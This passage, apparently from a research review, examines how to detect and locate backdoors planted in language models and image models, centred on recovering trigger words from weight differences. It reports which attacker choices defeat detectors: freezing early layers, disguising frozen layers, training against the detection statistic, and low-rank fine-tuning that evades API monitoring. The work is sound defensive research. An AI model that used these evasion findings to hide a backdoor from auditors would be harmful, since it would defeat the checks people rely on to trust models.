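| Score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 | **0.38** | **0.36** | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned data, which usually changes every block, so the peak at blocks 3 and 4 does not show that the attacker changed only those blocks. The location of the peak also depends on the architecture. With the same kind of attack, blocks 3 to 5 stood out in a related transformer (ViT-B/16), and the last of four stages stood out in two convolutional networks.

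The scores measure how far the trigger shifts the activations, so an unaltered block can score high by passing on or amplifying a shift that began earlier. Dividing by the length of the clean activation can also move the peak. For example, a shift of 4 against a clean activation of length 10 scores 0.40, while a larger shift of 6 against a length of 24 scores 0.25. Any visible patch changes an image model's activations, so an auditor would need the same trigger's scores in an untampered CLIP to know how much of the peak is due to the backdoor.

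The selected blocks are nevertheless a good place to intervene. Sun and colleagues retrained only the most affected neurons in them, which reduced attack success in ViT-B/32 from 99.2% to 0.2% but also lowered clean accuracy from 61% to 55%. As with activation patching, this success doesn't show that the attacker altered those blocks. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly warns that features that detect a trigger in a language model do not necessarily control the behaviour, even though some identified triggered prompts almost perfectly.

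Tracing also depends on recovering a trigger that uses the backdoor. When Sun and colleagues used the disruptive pattern from their first step in place of the reconstructed trigger, average attack success after the repair was 53% instead of 0.1%. The pattern produced the attacker's label, but evidently not through the same internal route. An auditor of a language model could be misled in the same way by mistaking a jailbreak for the trigger and tracing it.

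Wang and colleagues tested whether the recovered trigger activates the same neurons as the original. They measured the average activation of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer most involved in each backdoor. In the PubFig model it was 5.4 on clean images, 19.3 with the recovered trigger and 25.9 with the original. In Trojan Square the figures were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1. The recovered trigger there activated the same neurons, but only about half as strongly.

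An auditor who recovers the trigger can also use causal patching and, if they have the base model, block replacement. A trigger read from the weights alone, as in Khilar, would serve the same purpose.

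## Whether confinement to a few layers makes a backdoor easier or harder to find

Khilar also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of confinement, planting the same kind of backdoor in models with every layer free to change, with layers 0 to 5 frozen, and with layers 0 to 12 frozen. Khilar then searched each model's weights for the trigger in the same way. Freezing more layers made the trigger harder to recover but did not weaken the backdoor.

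### Reading a trigger from the weights

If fine-tuning teaches a model to watch for the word "ledger", the changes to some readers (the matrices that take the residual stream as input) should act strongly on the model's internal representation of that word. Khilar measures this for every token k in the vocabulary, at each scanned layer:

```
strength:         σ(k) = average over the readers of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

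standard score:   z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average for k) / (clean spread for k)
```

Here x(k) is the input that the layer's readers receive when token k follows a short neutral opening such as "In the year", averaged over five openings. Khilar records it from the base model, so the auditor doesn't have to run the suspect. In this formula, ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same base, rather than minus the base's weights. Repeating the calculation on pairs of clean fine-tunes gives the clean average and spread for each token, and five clean models give ten pairs.

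Suppose a reader's ΔW is the small matrix from the first section, with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1). A token represented as (1, 1) has a strength of 4, and one represented as (1, −1) has a strength of 2. If (1, 1) averages 3.5 in the clean pairs with a spread of 1, its standard score is only 0.5. If (1, −1) averages 0.5 with a spread of 0.25, its standard score is 6. The second token is more suspicious despite its lower strength, because clean fine-tuning hardly affects it. In three models where Khilar compared the two rankings, only the standard score recovered the trigger, and it did so in all three.

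The method scans layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. It scores attention readers and MLP readers separately, so each token gets up to ten scores, of which the method keeps the highest. It then returns the top-ranked token made of at least three letters. It skips any group of readers that is identical to the base model's, because ΔW there contains only the clean model's changes and gives misleading scores. If all ten groups are unchanged, it scans the three earliest changed layers instead.

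### Recovery with some layers frozen

The main test used two small language models, SmolLM2-360M (32 layers) and GPT-2-medium (24 layers). Khilar built the trigger designs for SmolLM2 after settling all of these rules. The GPT-2 designs were new when Khilar settled the scoring formula, but were then used in experiments to choose which layers to scan. A recovery counts only if the method's single answer is one of the trigger's tokens.

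| Layers frozen | SmolLM2-360M | GPT-2-medium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 14 |
| 0 to 5 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 14 |
| 0 to 12 | 4 of 8 | not tested | 4 of 8 |

The fair comparison is within SmolLM2, where the method recovered the trigger in 8 of 8 models, then in 6 with layers 0 to 5 frozen and 4 with layers 0 to 12 frozen. A gap as large as 8 against 4 would arise by chance about one time in 13 if the models were independent, but they are not fully independent because the eight models share four trigger designs. Both misses with layers 0 to 5 frozen came from the design "Pelican dossier:", for which the method returned "hawk" or "folder". With layers 0 to 12 frozen, a list of five candidates would have included a trigger token in 6 of the 8 models.

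Khilar also chose which layers to scan knowing that the trigger shows up in layers 6 and 8 when layers 0 to 5 are frozen. The 12 of 14 result may therefore overstate how well the scan would work against an attacker who freezes different layers.

None of these backdoors is strictly confined to a few layers. Freezing layers 0 to 5 of SmolLM2 leaves 26 layers free to change, and freezing layers 0 to 12 leaves 19. Fitting a change with the same total norm into the remaining layers would raise the norm in each by only 11% or 30%, respectively. Confining it to two layers would make the norm in each four times as large, which might help a detector considerably. Khilar's experiment mostly measures the effect of moving a backdoor away from the scanned layers and provides little evidence about the effect of concentrating it.

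Detecting that a model had a backdoor was easier than naming the trigger. Khilar flagged a model if its highest score exceeded the highest score from a held-out set of clean models. This caught every backdoored model tested, including those with frozen layers, but it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate. Rescaling each model's changes to the size typical of clean models removed those false alarms without missing any backdoors. With only six clean models, however, the false-positive rate could be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence).

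A high score may also mean only that a model learned to detect a phrase. In a related search of the readers, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the trigger ranked first or second for three of their five backdoors. It also ranked in the top three for the harmless controls, because those had trained on the same prompts. Khilar's decoys partly address this concern, because they appeared in training as often as the trigger and the method still picked the trigger in most models.

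All of Khilar's models have at most half a billion parameters, and they were trained on the same synthetic task and payload with their embeddings fixed. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, a large share. Each design with frozen layers had two or three training runs. A third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave similar results (6 of 6 unrestricted, 5 of 6 with layers 0 to 5 frozen), but Khilar excludes it from the count because it learned the task poorly. Larger models could behave differently. For example, the spread of update norms identified backdoored adapters much less reliably at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion.

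### How the trigger's position follows the freeze

With layers 0 to 5 frozen, the trigger ranks in the thousands at layers 0 to 4 but first at layers 6 and 8. With layers 0 to 12 frozen, the signal appears at layer 14, which the normal scan doesn't cover. Training seems to make some of the earliest unfrozen weights that read the residual stream respond to the trigger, probably because the residual stream represents the current word most clearly in early layers.

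This movement affects how an auditor should represent each token. A simpler version of the method uses the token's embedding at every layer instead of the input that the layer actually receives. Khilar compared the two versions on four trigger designs during development:

| Weights frozen | Recovered using embeddings | Recovered using each layer's input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| MLPs in layers 0 to 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
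| Everything in layers 0 to 5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Both misses in the last column were the capitalised "Protocol", where the trigger had "protocol". By layer 6 the model has transformed a token's embedding so much that the simpler version no longer detects the trigger. Freezing six layers was therefore enough to make a method fail that had worked perfectly on unrestricted training. Measuring the right input recovered most of the lost performance.

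When the auditor has the exact base model and the frozen layers are untouched, the trigger's rank at each layer adds little to localization, because subtracting the base weights already shows which layers changed. The rank could help if later training has changed every layer. A trigger word that ranks in the thousands up to layer 4 and first from layer 6 suggests that the malicious training started around layer 5 or 6. But an auditor can look up the trigger's rank only after finding the trigger. Unrestricted training also produces a strong signal in the early layers, so the signal doesn't show how many later layers changed.

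### Why scanning more layers did not help

When attackers disguised the frozen layers and those layers extended past the scan, the method's recovery fell to 0 of 16 models. Scanning layers 0 to 20 recovered nothing from these models either.

In one of Khilar's models, scanning layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first, while scanning layers 0 to 20 missed it. The signal was present in the wider scan, but noise from other layers hid it. The highest standard score from a clean model varies from 0.9 to 14.7 between groups of readers. Suppose the trigger scores 8 at layer 14, where clean models never exceed 3, and an irrelevant word scores 12 at another layer, where clean models often reach 14. The trigger's score is much more unusual, but a method that keeps the highest score returns the irrelevant word.

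The same thing happened without any disguise. With layers 0 to 12 frozen, scanning the three earliest changed layers recovered 4 of 8 triggers, while scanning layers 14 to 20 recovered 2.

Khilar tried dividing each score by the highest score a clean model reached in the same place. Recovery fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8 for unrestricted backdoors and from 4 of 8 to 2 of 8 with layers 0 to 12 frozen. Layers that change a lot during fine-tuning produce both more noise and more signal, so the division removed both. In the MLPs, the clean maximum averaged 9.3 over layers 0 to 8, where the trigger usually shows up, and 3.3 over layers 10 to 20. The maximum also differed by a factor of two to three between two clean models, so it is unreliable when an auditor has only a few of them.

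Attackers who trained against the statistic also defeated it in all eight models tested, without weakening the backdoor. But in each of those models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer's attention or MLP readers. Listing the top word from each group of readers would have found it, but Khilar has not measured how many false leads this list would give on clean models.

### Why the backdoor survived a reset of the scanned weights

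Khilar reset all the scanned readers, which were in only five even-numbered layers, and attack success was still 0.97. The writers in those layers and everything in layers 1, 3, 5 and 7 kept their trained weights. After unrestricted training, these weights were evidently enough to recognise the trigger and produce the payload. The backdoor did not depend on the scanned weights, although they contained a readable trace of the trigger.

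The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. Further training on clean data completely removed the backdoor from one Qwen2.5-0.5B model, but the method still returned a trigger token first.

Resetting blocks is more informative when tampering is confined, because the auditor has only a few altered blocks to restore and test instead of dozens.

### Restricting the type of matrix

An attacker can also leave certain matrices unchanged in every block. The reader-only whale model by Petrowitsch and colleagues does this, so it restricts the type of matrix and not the layers. They compared it with the ordinary backdoor and with a copy whose hidden units they had reordered and rescaled. The table gives the best rank of any whale word, out of 72,558:

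| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden units reordered | Only readers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔW | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| ΔWJ | 43 | 432 | 2,327 |
| ΔWJ++ | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| ADL with J | 22 | 22 | 1 |
| ADL with J⁺⁺ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The backdoor worked in both altered versions, which mentioned whales in response to 95% to 98% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others. The three weight methods no longer found the target, but the methods that compare activations or outputs still did.

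The weight methods decode writer matrices, which were identical in the reader-only model and the base model. Subtracting the base model's weights would still show an auditor exactly which matrices had changed. Khilar's statistic uses reader matrices and might recover the trigger from such a model, but nobody seems to have tried it.

ADL's improvement from 131st to 4th does not show that restricting the matrices makes a backdoor more visible in activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the readers with a rank-64 LoRA adapter and the ordinary backdoor with full fine-tuning, so the two models differ in more than the choice of matrices. They also trained each version only once.

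Low-rank training can instead make tampering harder to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitors models through their output probabilities and finds LoRA fine-tuning much harder to notice than full fine-tuning after the same number of steps. After 256 steps, full fine-tuning had moved the weights about 250 times as far as LoRA had. But those were ordinary fine-tunes, and an attacker would keep training until the payload worked. Diff Mining found the finished reader-only backdoor as easily as the fully fine-tuned one.

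### Other comparisons

No one appears to have published an experiment that plants the same backdoor in two or three blocks of a language model, then in all of them, and runs the same detectors on both versions. The closest comparisons either also change something else or use older models.

Zhuang and colleagues tested two filters that a server in federated learning can use to reject unusual-looking updates from participants. The filters accepted at most 17% of the updates that poisoned a whole image classifier, and between 68% and 100% of those that poisoned only a few layers. However, the attackers had also disguised the confined updates. The filters accepted these even more often than updates from honest participants, which confinement alone would not explain.

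*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* compares where a trigger affects the activations of BERT, an older language model. After ordinary poisoning, the trigger mainly affected the upper layers and hardly changed the lower ones. After poisoning directed at the first layers, the trigger affected those layers, but its effect faded in the last few. An auditor who read only the last layers might therefore find the ordinary backdoor easier to detect, while one who read only the first layers would find the backdoor directed at those layers easier to detect.

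Activation methods do not always need to examine the exact layer that was changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports about the same detection performance at every depth tested between layers 14 and 26, although the best single feature caught only 25% of the backdoor's activations, with no false alarms. The paper offers two explanations for the similar performance across layers. An early layer may write the signal to the residual stream, which carries it forward. If so, an auditor could detect a confined change from many later layers. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have stored the backdoor in several layers at once, in which case the result might not apply to a confined change.

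### Limits from cryptography

Assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) show that for some networks no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, so no efficient detector can work on every backdoor. Confining a backdoor to a few layers does not remove this limit, because in the construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), only the first layer differs from honest training. These proofs concern image classifiers and simpler networks, not fine-tuned language models. An auditor who has the exact original model can still subtract its weights to find which ones changed, even if no test can show that the change is malicious.

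Data poisoning is more limited. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers a defender who wants to reconstruct the rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. Suppose the attacker teaches the model this rule through labelled examples, and the resulting backdoor misses 3% of triggered inputs and fires on 1% of others. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model with the same error rates, which disagrees with the attacker's rule on at most 3% of inputs. Because the attacker's training is itself a method for learning the rule, poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples.

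Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the rule was chosen to be hard to learn.

The theorem depends on how information about the trigger reaches the weights, not on how many layers change. Freezing a fixed set of layers is an ordinary training setting, so the theorem also covers poisoned training of a few blocks. It seems to cover a direct edit calculated only from labelled examples, such as the three-block edit by Li and colleagues, but not an edit that writes a secret directly into the weights. The theorem has limited practical value for an auditor, because the defender needs representative triggered inputs with correct labels and the theorem does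 not help find the first one.

### How the answer depends on the auditor's access

Confined tampering is easier to locate if the auditor has the exact original model and nobody has changed the suspect model since the attack. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's identifies the altered blocks, however small the change. Unrestricted poisoning changes every block, so no block stands out. Confinement helps less with deciding whether the change is malicious, because harmless fine-tunes also freeze layers or attach adapters to only a few of them.

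If a benign fine-tune has since changed the whole model, concentrating the tampering in a few layers still strengthens its signal. In the earlier random-matrix example, a rank-one edit stood out only above a strength of 64s. A combined strength of 200s would therefore be clear in two matrices (141s each) but hidden in 32 (35s each). Real fine-tunes do not change all layers equally, so the auditor also needs to know how much change is normal at each depth. Liu and colleagues restored small groups of neighbouring layers in fine-tuned models to their original weights and measured how much worse the models became. The layers ranked similarly whichever fine-tuning dataset they used, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87 in five models. Clean fine-tunes on other tasks can therefore give an auditor a rough idea of which layers ordinary training relies on most.

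Confinement can make a backdoor harder to find when the auditor's method examines only some layers. Khilar's early scan lost half the triggers when training started at layer 13. A detector that examines only late layers would be prone to miss tampering confined to early ones. No single depth is best for every method. Khilar recovered triggers from early readers in full fine-tunes, while the LoRA statistics of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues separated benign from poisoned adapters much better at layer 21 than at layers 3 or 9. Examining every layer avoids this problem, but the auditor must then keep each layer's results separate, or noise from unaffected layers can hide the signal.

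The same applies to activations. Reading only the layers that seem important is no substitute for reading them all, because edits can succeed in layers that this selection would leave out, as Hase and colleagues found for facts. For an auditor who can see only the model's outputs, confinement matters only if it changes how the model behaves.
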